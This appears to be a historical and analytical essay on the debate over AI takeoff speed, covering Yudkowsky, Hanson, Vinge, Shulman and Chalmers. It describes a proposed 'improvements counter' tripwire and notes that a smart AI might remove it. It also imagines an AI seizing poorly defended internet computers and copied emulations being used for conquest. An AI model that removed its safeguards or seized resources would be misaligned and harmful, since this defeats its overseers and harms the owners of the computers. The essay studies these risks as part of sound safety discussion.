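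The Institute's preference for theory follows from the same concern. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that a self-improving AI might rewrite itself a million times in a row, and that every change would have to avoid catastrophe. If each change independently carries a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the chance of getting through all of them is only about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires cutting the risk per change to about one in a hundred million. No practical amount of testing can establish a risk that low, so they hoped for something closer to mathematical proof, and suggested that theorists study designs that modify themselves while keeping stable goals.

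The calculation depends on the errors being permanent. If people can inspect the AI after every thousand changes and restore an earlier version, they can tolerate a much higher error rate. They would have time to do this only if takeoff were slow enough.

Yudkowsky expected little help from outside the project. He opposed regulation because he thought lawmakers would demand "unbreakable" rules, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and that no court could check the things that mattered. He thought humanity could not give up AI altogether, since computing power would keep getting cheaper until a rogue state or a lone hacker could build one. He preferred to trust that the brightest researchers would run the most advanced projects and would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. This relied heavily on an assumption about who would be in the lead. Researchers can easily be skilled at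 building AI without caring enough about its effects, and a hard takeoff would make that more dangerous.

### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky did make some provision for slowing down. In *Creating Friendly AI* he discussed Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat made up of rules of thumb that could rewrite one another. Eurisko never came close to a takeoff, but Yudkowsky thought Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk by switching it on, because the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists calculated, before testing a bomb, whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

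He proposed that every self-improving program, however primitive, should have an "improvements counter". For example, if a program that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day made 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter would alert the programmers, save the program's state and shut it down. The program would check the counter after every improvement, because "a lot can happen in an hour".

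Yudkowsky then refined the idea by counting only improvements that nobody had reviewed, so that programmers who were watching could press a button to let a fast run continue. He also considered an immediate shutdown rather drastic, so at 50,000 unreviewed improvements the AI would only stop improving itself and call for help. It would shut down at 51,000, and an emergency mechanism would trigger at 51,050 in case the AI ignored its instructions.

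The counter detects discontinuities. Fifty days' progress in one day is 49 days ahead of the trend, by the method AI Impacts later used for technologies in general. As Yudkowsky pointed out, the counter's weakness is that it counts improvements without measuring how large they are. It would therefore not be set off by an AI that made forty brilliant changes to itself.

Yudkowsky called this a makeshift safeguard. A sufficiently intelligent AI would notice the mechanism and might remove it, so the AI would eventually need to understand why growing too far without guidance was dangerous, and choose to wait. The wait also had to be short, because if other projects were close behind, a careful team that paused for a year might lose its lead to a careless one. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout.

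Controlled ascent is hard to reconcile with the table, because a pause for human input is useless if nobody can provide input during the takeoff. But the pause makes sense as a low-effort precaution in case the takeoff is a little slower than the worst case.

### Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge in 2005

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian of these years, did not expect a hard takeoff. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that computers would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045. Between those dates, people would gradually merge with their machines, using implants to replace or extend parts of the brain. Kurzweil accepted that AI could be dangerous, but he thought the best defence was to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, because AI would develop within society and reflect its values.

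That plan is reasonable if takeoff lasts sixteen years and involves everybody, but nearly useless if one AI in one laboratory takes off over a weekend. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expected superintelligence within the century, and much of their disagreement about safety came from their different views of how it would arrive.

Vinge (2005) compared soft and hard takeoff in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference that September. He cited Kurzweil, Moravec and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* as examples of a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, the transition takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes without obvious warning signs. Vinge considered this plausible and perhaps likely. He also called it "a Very Bad Thing", closer to an avalanche or an earthquake than to a social change, and quite possibly beyond any rational planning. He said it might begin as a side effect of an innocent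 experiment.

Vinge and Yudkowsky largely agreed about the danger, but Vinge wanted to steer away from a hard takeoff. He favoured using computers to amplify human intelligence, because better-equipped people might keep up with events as the takeoff approached. He admitted that amplification might not slow the takeoff, but thought that at least somebody would be thinking about what was happening, and that the internet could bring in very large numbers of people to help. He didn't propose a ban, because he thought the arguments that bans are futile were very good.

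Vinge raised an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who thought it could be a mistake to give humans godlike powers first, because human brains carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history and a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2001, writing that humans evolved a tendency to abuse power and that an AI need not have one. Vinge accepted that the danger was real and suggested keeping the research public and spreading its benefits widely, so that no small group got far ahead.

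Vinge's proposal relies on people with amplified intelligence keeping pace with the machines. If an AI can go from human level to superintelligence in 100 hours, researchers who think two or three times as well as before might not keep up for more than the first few hours. The proposal is most useful in the years before a takeoff, when it might change which kind of takeoff happens.

### The assumption reaches risk scholars

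Most of this material circulated among people who already took the Singularity seriously. Yudkowsky then wrote a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), an Oxford University Press collection that also covered natural disasters, other unintended consequences of human activity, and hostile acts. In the foreword, the cosmologist Martin Rees wrote that risks that seem unlikely but would have colossal consequences deserved far more attention, which resembles Yudkowsky's reasoning about the 0.1% chance. Rees gave superintelligent machines only a couple of sentences, and advised readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar".

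Yudkowsky (2006) opened his draft, dated 31 August, by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. The published version, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), keeps the engineering rule that designers should assume the AI has absolute power, because this exposes broken designs. If an AI would hurt people when given absolute power, its design is wrong even if it never gets that power.

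Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942, to answer readers who doubted that slow AI research could lead to a sudden takeoff. For weeks the physicists added material and nothing dramatic happened. Then each neutron began to produce an average of 1.0006 further neutrons, and the reaction sustained itself, whereas at 0.9994 it would have died out. Yudkowsky argued that an AI might likewise change very little until each self-improvement led, on average, to slightly more than one further improvement.

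The comparison shows how steady work can lead to an abrupt change, but crossing a threshold doesn't determine how fast the change happens. If each round multiplies the reaction by 1.0006, it takes about 1,155 rounds to double. The Chicago reactor completed those rounds in two minutes. If a round of self-improvement took an AI a week, doubling at the same rate would take 22 years, unless the improvements also made the rounds shorter or more productive. Yudkowsky expected they would, but the reactor is not evidence for that.

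He repeated his two earlier reasons for assuming large jumps in intelligence, that the assumption was conservative and that such jumps were actually probable. He added a third, that the assumption discouraged people from trying to build AI without really understanding it. This third reason would hold even if the assumption were false, because it concerns the assumption's effect on researchers.

The chapter became the standard introduction to the subject for a while. Yudkowsky and colleagues recommended it as the general overview of catastrophic risks from AI in a short 2010 paper, but they made the claim about speed more cautiously there. They wrote that an intelligence explosion "may be sudden" and that diminishing returns could slow it down. They still thought the first AI able to do AI research as well as humans might reach superintelligence before researchers and policy-makers could develop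 adequate safety measures.

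## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In 2008, the year Yudkowsky's chapter came out, he and Hanson resumed an argument they had left unfinished on the Extropians' list a decade earlier. They traded a few posts on Overcoming Bias in June and several dozen more in November and December. Carl Shulman, who mostly took Yudkowsky's side, and the economist James Miller also wrote guest posts. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the exchange has "a kind of iconic status" among transhumanists.

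### What both men accepted

Early in the November exchange, Hanson listed what he thought they agreed on. Both thought machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and would more likely than not arrive within a century. They saw two feasible routes to it, writing an AI by hand or scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program, called a whole-brain emulation or "em". Hanson thought emulations were somewhat more likely to come first, and Yudkowsky thought the opposite. Both wanted somebody to work out how to make machine intelligences friendly.

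Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, suddenly and without warning. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky himself used stronger wording, calling a fast, local increase in ability "likely" at some point, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of the two men's predictions. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and he expected the resulting AI to be far smarter than anything else around.

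But Hanson also expected very rapid change. He thought the next great speed-up in history would leave the world economy doubling every week to month. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which is a fast takeoff by any definition based on calendar time. So the two men disagreed less about how long takeoff would take than about whether one machine would end up with most of the gains.

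### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden speed-up

Yudkowsky built his case on "optimization power", the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. If someone shuffled a car's atoms at random, the result would almost certainly not travel anywhere, so a process that reliably produces cars must be very good at finding rare arrangements. Natural selection also finds rare arrangements, but it needs many generations of trial and error, while human engineers can do comparable work in an afternoon.

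Yudkowsky then distinguished the search process from the things it finds. A cat is much more complicated than the cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction that produced it, but cats do nothing to improve that cycle. He had argued in 2002 that the same was true of human culture and the brain that produced it. A few discoveries did improve the search process. Sex changed how natural selection works, and writing and science changed how people think. He considered these exceptions rare and fairly shallow, but thought progress had still sped up after them.

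Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would continually improve the searcher. He illustrated the effect with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly with time, but if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He called this folding the graph in on itself. Human brains had produced roughly exponential progress while hardly changing, so he expected a self-improving AI to produce something more extreme.

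He also listed five sources of discontinuity:

- Cascades, in which one change opens the way to the next. Farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records led to writing.
- Cycles, in which the output of a repeatable process feeds its next round, as in the Chicago reactor.
- Insight, in which one idea makes a whole class of problems cheap to solve, as calculus did.
- Recursion, in which the AI improves the abilities that it uses to make improvements.
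- "Magic", his name for whatever a smarter mind would find that people can't foresee, as the Victorians foresaw flying machines but not nanotechnology.

What Yudkowsky called "magic" is a reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't support any particular speed of takeoff. His "cascades" show that a search can suddenly start to produce results without getting any faster, which he described by saying that humans "fell up the stairs".

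Yudkowsky relied more on the reactor comparison. He admitted that it was inexact, because a reactor repeats the same step while an AI has to invent a new improvement each time. He still thought it made sense to ask whether an average improvement would lead to more than one further improvement.

Yudkowsky gave two examples of programs whose self-improvement stalled. The first was an optimising compiler. If it makes itself 20% faster, it has time to find a few more savings when it runs on its own code again, but the total gain might go from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and would never pass 25%. The second was Eurisko, Lenat's self-rewriting program, which became champion of a space-war game called Traveller without ever having played a human before. Then it stopped improving, and Lenat couldn't get it any further. Yudkowsky blamed this on a lack of insight, which is plausible. But since the self-improving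 programs he could cite had all stalled, he had to find his evidence for explosive growth elsewhere, mainly in human evolution.

### The soft takeoff keyhole

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a self-improvement loop should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM". He argued that a soft takeoff would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate through every change of hardware and method, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

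One reader of *Hard Takeoff* replied that there is no keyhole in the equation Yudkowsky had used as an illustration. It says that ability *y* grows at a rate proportional to itself, d*y*/d*t* = *m y*, and *m* can be as large or as small as you like. The objection also holds if we let the returns vary. Suppose that

d*y*/d*t* = *m y*ᵃ

If *a* is 1, a 1% gain in ability makes improvement about 1% faster. The speedup is smaller if *a* is below 1 and larger if it is above 1. In this example, the AI starts out improving at 50% a year.

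| *a* | Time to become 1,000 times as able |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 years |
| 0.8 | 30 years |
| 1 | 14 years |
| 1.2 | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 3.9 years |
| 2 | 2 years |

Growth becomes infinite in finite time whenever *a* is above 1, but the length of the takeoff does not change sharply at that point. A wide range of returns gives a takeoff of between four and thirty years, and even with *a* above 1, takeoff takes years when growth starts at 50% a year. Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later made returns of this kind the central question.

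Yudkowsky replied to his readers that human timescales are a small part of the possible range. An AI could in principle improve over microseconds or over millions of years, so he saw no reason to expect a pace that suits us. Another reader answered that the AI would start on a human timescale, because humans would be doing all the work on it, possibly for many years. That seems right, so the starting pace shouldn't be treated as a random draw from every possible pace.

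A hard takeoff needs an abrupt change of pace, and *Hard Takeoff* suggests several possible causes. One is a sudden gain in resources. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a great many. If 10,000 times as much computing power makes it ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and then less, because each improvement now applies to much more hardware. Another possible cause is speed of thought, a version of his older argument about accumulated hardware. Processors then ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so whoever got the design right could suddenly run high-grade thinking at computer speed.

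Yudkowsky expected the main break to come when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own code. On this view, the intelligence explosion depends on an ability that people could see developing, and a reader pointed out that this might give them years or decades of warning.

Yudkowsky refused to put numbers on any of this because he thought a real takeoff would contain too many jumps and bottlenecks for a mathematical model to predict. But the same reader asked how Yudkowsky could know that takeoff wouldn't take longer than six months if nobody can predict its trajectory.

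### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson used numbers to describe history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each of which ended when a faster kind of growth appeared with little warning.

| What began the new mode | Roughly how long ago |
|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years |
| Humans | 2 million years |
| Farming | 10,000 years |
| Industry | 200 years |

Hanson estimated that farming made growth about a hundred times as fast, and that the arrival of humans and of industry raised growth rates by similar factors. He inferred from the spacing of these transitions that another might already be overdue. If the next one made growth 200 times as fast, a world economy that doubles about every 15 years would double about every 27 days. Hanson put the new doubling time at between a week and a month, and thought the change from the old rate to the new one would take a few years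 at most.

In this forecast, the economy's growth rate changes abruptly, but its size doesn't jump. The economy then rises above the industrial trend so quickly that someone extending that trend would still see a large discontinuity within a year or two.

The obvious weakness is that there are only four modes. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought, as a statistician, that the data set was too small and that Hanson said too little about the mechanism, but he still found the idea well worth discussing (Haggstrom 2013, *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*). Hanson himself wasn't very confident in the pattern, and gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as it had.

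Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was making the same forecast for very different inventions. If the next big thing were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years. If it were an AI that thought millions of times faster than people and rewrote its own code, he saw no reason for growth to keep to one doubling a month. Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional. It covered whatever innovation came next, and some would have larger effects than others. This position is coherent, but it makes the estimate much less useful for forecasting the effects of self-improving AI in particular.

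### Tested abstractions or reasoning from causes

Hanson and Yudkowsky soon found that they disagreed about what counts as evidence. Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems by how well we understand them. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before launch because they understand each part precisely. People are habitually too optimistic about ordinary projects, so it works better to look at how long similar projects took, a method he called the outside view. Something really new has no similar cases, so he would reason loosely from causes and draw only the conclusions that seemed much more likely than the alternatives.

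Yudkowsky again used Moore's law as his example, but without the doublings he had calculated in 1996. He argued that human thought was one of the main causes of the steady improvement in chips, so if much better-designed minds thinking a million times faster took over the research, progress ought to speed up, no matter how long the old trend had lasted.

Hanson disliked the choice between surface analogy and deep causes. He argued that all reasoning ignores some details, and that which details matter depends on the purpose. A hammer's length and the weight of its head matter if you want to know how hard it hits, while its conductivity matters if you are deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. Hanson wanted to rely on economists' abstractions about innovation and growth because thousands of researchers had tested them on other cases over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had devised his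 own and hardly anyone else had tried to use them. Yudkowsky replied that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion.

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if innovations that improve the search matter most, the largest speed-ups should coincide with the beginning of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. The record didn't fit this prediction well. Of five major events in the early fossil record, perhaps two were of the right kind. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write and it didn't help farmers much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution, and Hanson suspected that industry really depended on networks of specialists.

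Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to make predictions of that sort. He argued that a faster search need not show up as growth. For example, a new kind of wolf might use 10% more energy and be 20% better at hunting. If the supply of prey is fixed, the new wolves replace the old ones, but there are fewer of them. He added that an innovation could be enormous without improving the search, by opening up many new possibilities.

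The reply is fair, but if the theory is compatible with almost any historical record, then the record doesn't support it either. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect the theory to. Yudkowsky answered that this depended on how much he wanted to do with the theory, and that he was using it to answer only easy questions, such as whether the curves would fall in the narrow range that allows a soft takeoff. The table above suggests that this question isn't easy.

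Hanson's method had the same weakness as in 1998, because it relied on abstractions that economists had tested only where humans did the thinking. Yudkowsky first claimed that economists didn't study where discoveries come from, but he withdrew the claim after Hanson and a reader pointed him to a sizeable literature on the subject.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson's main objection was to locality. He had opened the November exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are especially good for improving one another. The company sells almost nothing and uses its best tools to make better ones, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. If nothing would, he saw no reason to find the plan more believable when the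 tools were AI minds.

Hanson thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying a strategy of using tools to build better tools. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that his team do this with computers. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. Engelbart was right about where computing was going, and he had a skilled team and a long head start, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

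Yudkowsky replied that a computer gave Engelbart perhaps a 10% advantage on some problems, and that a computer mouse doesn't design better mice. He added that the outcome might have been different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Haggstrom roughly estimated that writing might take up 2% of research time, so even a perfect word processor can't help much, while the thinking inside an AI might make up 90%. He then asked whether the second loop wouldn't also fizzle out once everything apart from thinking became the bottleneck.

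Cutting the 2% to nothing makes research about 2% faster, while cutting the 90% to nothing makes it ten times as fast. Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about an AI that does most of the research. But a tenfold speedup is still far short of a takeoff in hours, and to exceed it the AI would have to speed up experiments and deliveries as well.

### Would the gains stay in one place?

Even a very fast loop would not help UberTool if everyone else could copy its tools. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. Leads are larger when competitors start with unequal resources, when early wins help with later ones, and when success depends on a few crucial design choices. They are smaller when competitors buy from one another, share standards, or can find out what the others are doing.

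Hanson thought that innovations leaking to competitors explained much of why some historical leads were smaller than others. The ancestors of present life on Earth eliminated every trace of any other kind. Early humans left chimpanzees far behind because genes that improved the human brain had almost no way to spread to another species. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could watch and imitate them. Hanson therefore argued that to expect one AI to pull far ahead, we need to know what would stop its innovations from spreading to other AIs. He also asked why an unfriendly AI would go to war when it could trade.

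Yudkowsky's first answer was that people can't install a better brain algorithm, even if offered one. That is a good reason to expect machines to outpace humans, but it doesn't explain why one machine would outpace the others.

Yudkowsky also doubted that AI systems could easily share what they learned. At every conference on general AI he had attended, researchers presented designs so different that he could hardly imagine one system using what another had learned. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as saying that even AIs of the same design would have trouble. If two of them learned about apples separately, each would build later ideas on its own private concept of an apple, and neither could easily read the other's thoughts. Hanson expected the variety to disappear. He wrote that new technologies often come in many styles at first, and gave steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail as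 examples. Most producers then settle on one design, which makes it much easier to share improvements.

Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue about trade in which a sceptic insists that early humans will trade ideas with chimpanzees, because trade benefits even a partner who is worse at everything. The other speaker replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return is worth. The reply is sound economics, since trade is worthwhile only when the gains exceed the effort of trading. But the argument applies much less to trade among AIs of similar ability than to trade between humans and a superintelligence.

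### A few insights or a mass of knowledge

Locality also depends on what intelligence consists of. If a few deep ideas separate today's programs from a superhuman AI, a small team might find the last of them and keep it secret. But if intelligence is mostly a huge stock of particular knowledge and skills, a small team can't assemble it quickly in secret.

Yudkowsky held the first view. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that in 2011 he estimated that about ten more insights were needed, or perhaps only one or two important ones. Hanson thought that a few insights help almost everywhere and very many help only a little. In one of his examples, even people with somewhat better brains would lose to the rest of humanity if they had to start from nothing in a forest, because the rest of us have inherited so much. He later told AI Impacts that he might change his mind about intelligence if he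 saw big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this using the example of Cyc, the project Lenat took up after Eurisko. Lenat had concluded that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, so his team began entering everyday facts by hand, in a form a program could use for logical inference. Hanson admired the project and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but nothing in it would connect the symbol for "apple" with actual apples.

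Hanson could have been wrong about Cyc but still right that an AI needs an enormous amount of knowledge, because it might not be able to get that knowledge from hand-written sentences.

### Emulations

Hanson preferred to discuss takeoff through brain emulations, the route he understood best. In his scenario, almost nobody funds the work while a 1% chance of success costs a trillion dollars. Once that chance costs less than a billion, dozens of groups try, and most fail within a decade. Eventually one group produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, the news attracts huge investment, and rivals copy the approach. Hanson couldn't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he didn't see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

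Developers would then race to make emulations cheaper. Hanson expected several large savings to come easily at first, followed by a long series of small ones. Once an emulation cost much less than the wages of the workers it could replace, somebody would start selling them. The economy would move to a new, much faster growth rate. The leading firm might make trillions of dollars, and the leading country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but nobody would take it over.

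Shulman argued that this scenario also leads to a hard takeoff, because the first group with cheap emulations would put them to work on improving emulations. He described the process with three quantities. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years already spent on the design, *h* the amount of hardware the project has, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

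d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*

and *e* rises as *s* rises, since research makes emulations more efficient.

Suppose *e* is proportional to *s*, and the project doubles its efficiency once a year on its original hardware. With ten times the hardware, it doubles every five weeks, and with a hundred times the hardware, every four days. A government could quickly give the project a large part of the nation's server farms, so the speed-up could be abrupt. But if *e* rises only with the square root of *s*, efficiency increases by the same amount every month. More hardware makes that amount larger but doesn't start an explosion. Shulman expected good returns because a few thousand human researchers would still have been making substantial progress when emulations first became cheap enough, so millions of emulated researchers should make much more.

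Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. A firm's own emulations aren't really cheap to use for research, because the firm gives up the money it could have earned by renting them out. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that only the leader would know how to make cost-effective emulations, and that selling them would risk losing the secret. He also said that lenders need courts strong enough to make the winner repay them.

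Shulman's argument was stronger, at least about the first few months. Hanson's point about rent holds only if the project has customers. But in Hanson's own scenario, regulators and customers might take months or years to accept emulations, and in the meantime the leader could put millions of them to work on research while giving up little rent.

Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about whether emulations would obey. Shulman thought a project could scan a few loyal people, make millions of copies with the same aims, and use them to take control of the world. Hanson replied that even twins fight, and that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". Shulman then pointed to a problem in Hanson's own scenario, where emulations earn barely enough to pay for their hardware and their owners switch them off when a better-trained model comes along. He argued that if owners could control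 emulations well enough to prevent a revolt, a government could control them well enough to use them for conquest. Hanson suggested milder methods, such as tracking devices in the hardware and introducing new models slowly, and didn't believe these would lead to a world dictatorship.

Miller worried that governments would see themselves in a race before any emulation existed. The United States and China might both prefer to go slowly and make sure the emulations were friendly, but each would gain by taking more risks than the other.

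Yudkowsky remarked, "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed, and used the remark to argue that if most fooms are slow enough to invest in, people who predict a faster one have to explain why it is an exception.

### The live debate and its readers

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. The motion was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson argued against it. The motion was about locality, so someone who expected the world economy to double every week could still have voted against it.

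*Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) reports that Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and trailed by 32 to 33 afterwards. Hanson gave this little weight because he thought contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. The total also fell from 85 votes to 65 because, according to one listener's account of the recording, more people were undecided. In summary, Hanson thought it quite unlikely that one AI team could find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to world domination within a few weeks.

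A reader of that post pointed out that Hanson's arguments against locality were mostly about firms, but a large state begins with a sizeable share of the world's research resources and is better at keeping secrets. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States did, and with human-level AI, four years could be a very long time.

When MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013, readers were still divided. Haggstrom found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of it, and described their difference as one of style, with Hanson extending past trends and Yudkowsky combining explanations to deduce things nobody had seen yet. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would come gradually and from many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. Caplan argued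 that clever people don't get steadily cleverer and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Commenters replied that people can't edit their own brains, and that the levelling off might come far above human ability, a point Yudkowsky had made in 2008.

### What later machine learning suggests

Several of the side disputes can now be tested. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* checks them against developments in machine learning up to 2023 and concludes that Hanson did a little better overall.

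| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No | Language models far surpassed Cyc without using its knowledge |
| Which comes first, emulations or AI? | Emulations, by a small margin | AI | AI advanced rapidly, and emulations seemed as distant as in 2008 |
| Can AI projects easily use each other's work? | Yes, once designs converge | No | Most projects used similar neural networks, and researchers routinely adapted trained networks to new tasks |
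| What drives progress? | Hardware and accumulated knowledge | Mainly better algorithms | Computing power used for training doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020 |

The results on sharing weaken the case for a local takeoff the most, because Yudkowsky had expected incompatible designs to stop improvements from spreading between projects. The transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, might well count as the kind of key insight he had in mind. But its inventors published it, and their competitors soon used it.

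Yudkowsky's view of hardware turned out to be a poor forecast. He had guessed that a good enough programmer could run a mind about as smart as a human's on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even one from 1996. Nobody has shown that this is impossible. But the systems that transformed the field, beginning with the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012, depended on far more computing power than earlier ones, and they came increasingly from organisations that could afford it. Algorithms still matter, since better ones let developers do more with the same chips.

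It is harder to say who was right about knowledge. GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's belief that an AI would need what humans have accumulated. But it is one general system trained on raw text, and nobody had to write the facts in by hand. Yudkowsky has cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that mastered the game of Go without human examples, as evidence for his side. He has also said that he expected simple designs to work across many subjects, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no clear prediction of that kind in the debate.

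Small teams with a few great insights have so far mattered less than Yudkowsky expected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as a hundred or so small improvements on GPT-3, which sounds much more like Hanson's account of how tools develop. Yudkowsky can reply that humans were still doing nearly all of the research on these systems, and that his central prediction was about what happens once they no longer do most of it. The early evidence is therefore much stronger against a takeoff by one small project than against a fast takeoff.

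## From blog posts to Superintelligence, 2009 to 2014

Until about 2010, most of the case for a hard takeoff appeared only on mailing lists and blogs and in the Singularity Institute's own papers. Then academic philosophers took it up, and Yudkowsky tried to frame it as a problem in economics. In 2014 Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a dense book that became a Times best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. These works all defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, but their arguments depended on it happening at very different speeds.

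### Chalmers, Muehlhauser and Salamon

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if people build human-level AI, somewhat more intelligent AI will follow, and then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step should come soon after the one before, but Chalmers used "soon" to mean within decades, so the argument allows for a takeoff that lasts forty years.

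The argument relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent machines. If every generation of AI is 10% better than the one that designed it, the AI is about a thousand times as good after 73 generations. That takes 73 years if each generation takes a year, and about seventeen months if each takes a week, so the thesis is compatible with almost any pace.

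Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their design abilities differed relatively little, but Turing helped design the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also conflates intelligence with the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer.

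In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute argued that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. They relied largely on the advantages of software, which people can copy, edit and run on more hardware. None of the three claims specifies how long takeoff would last, though a shorter one would be harder to control.

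### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky wanted the argument to be more quantitative. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he quoted a review by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, which had found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Yudkowsky thought the missing quantity was the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more thinking an AI can do after using the results of its earlier thinking to get more chips, faster chips or better algorithms.

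To explain why the answer matters, he went back to the Chicago reactor. About 0.6% of its neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Each neutron led to 0.9946 prompt neutrons on average, so the reaction would have died out without the late ones. The late neutrons raised the figure to 1.0006, but the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the prompt neutrons had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

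So two feedback loops with the same return can run at very different speeds, depending on how long the return takes to arrive. An AI that rewrites its own code or rents more servers might benefit within hours, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes:

- An "intelligence fizzle", in which returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. If a million units of work produce 6 units of improvement, then reinvesting those 6 takes the total to 1,000,006, and the next round produces about 6.000003. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.
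- An "intelligence combustion", in which AIs contribute to the world economy much as people do. The economy's doubling time gradually falls to between a month and a year, and no single AI matters very much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed it.
- An "intelligence explosion", in which returns are large and come back quickly. The first AI to get such returns improves rapidly and then develops nanotechnology, much as in Yudkowsky's forecast of 2001.

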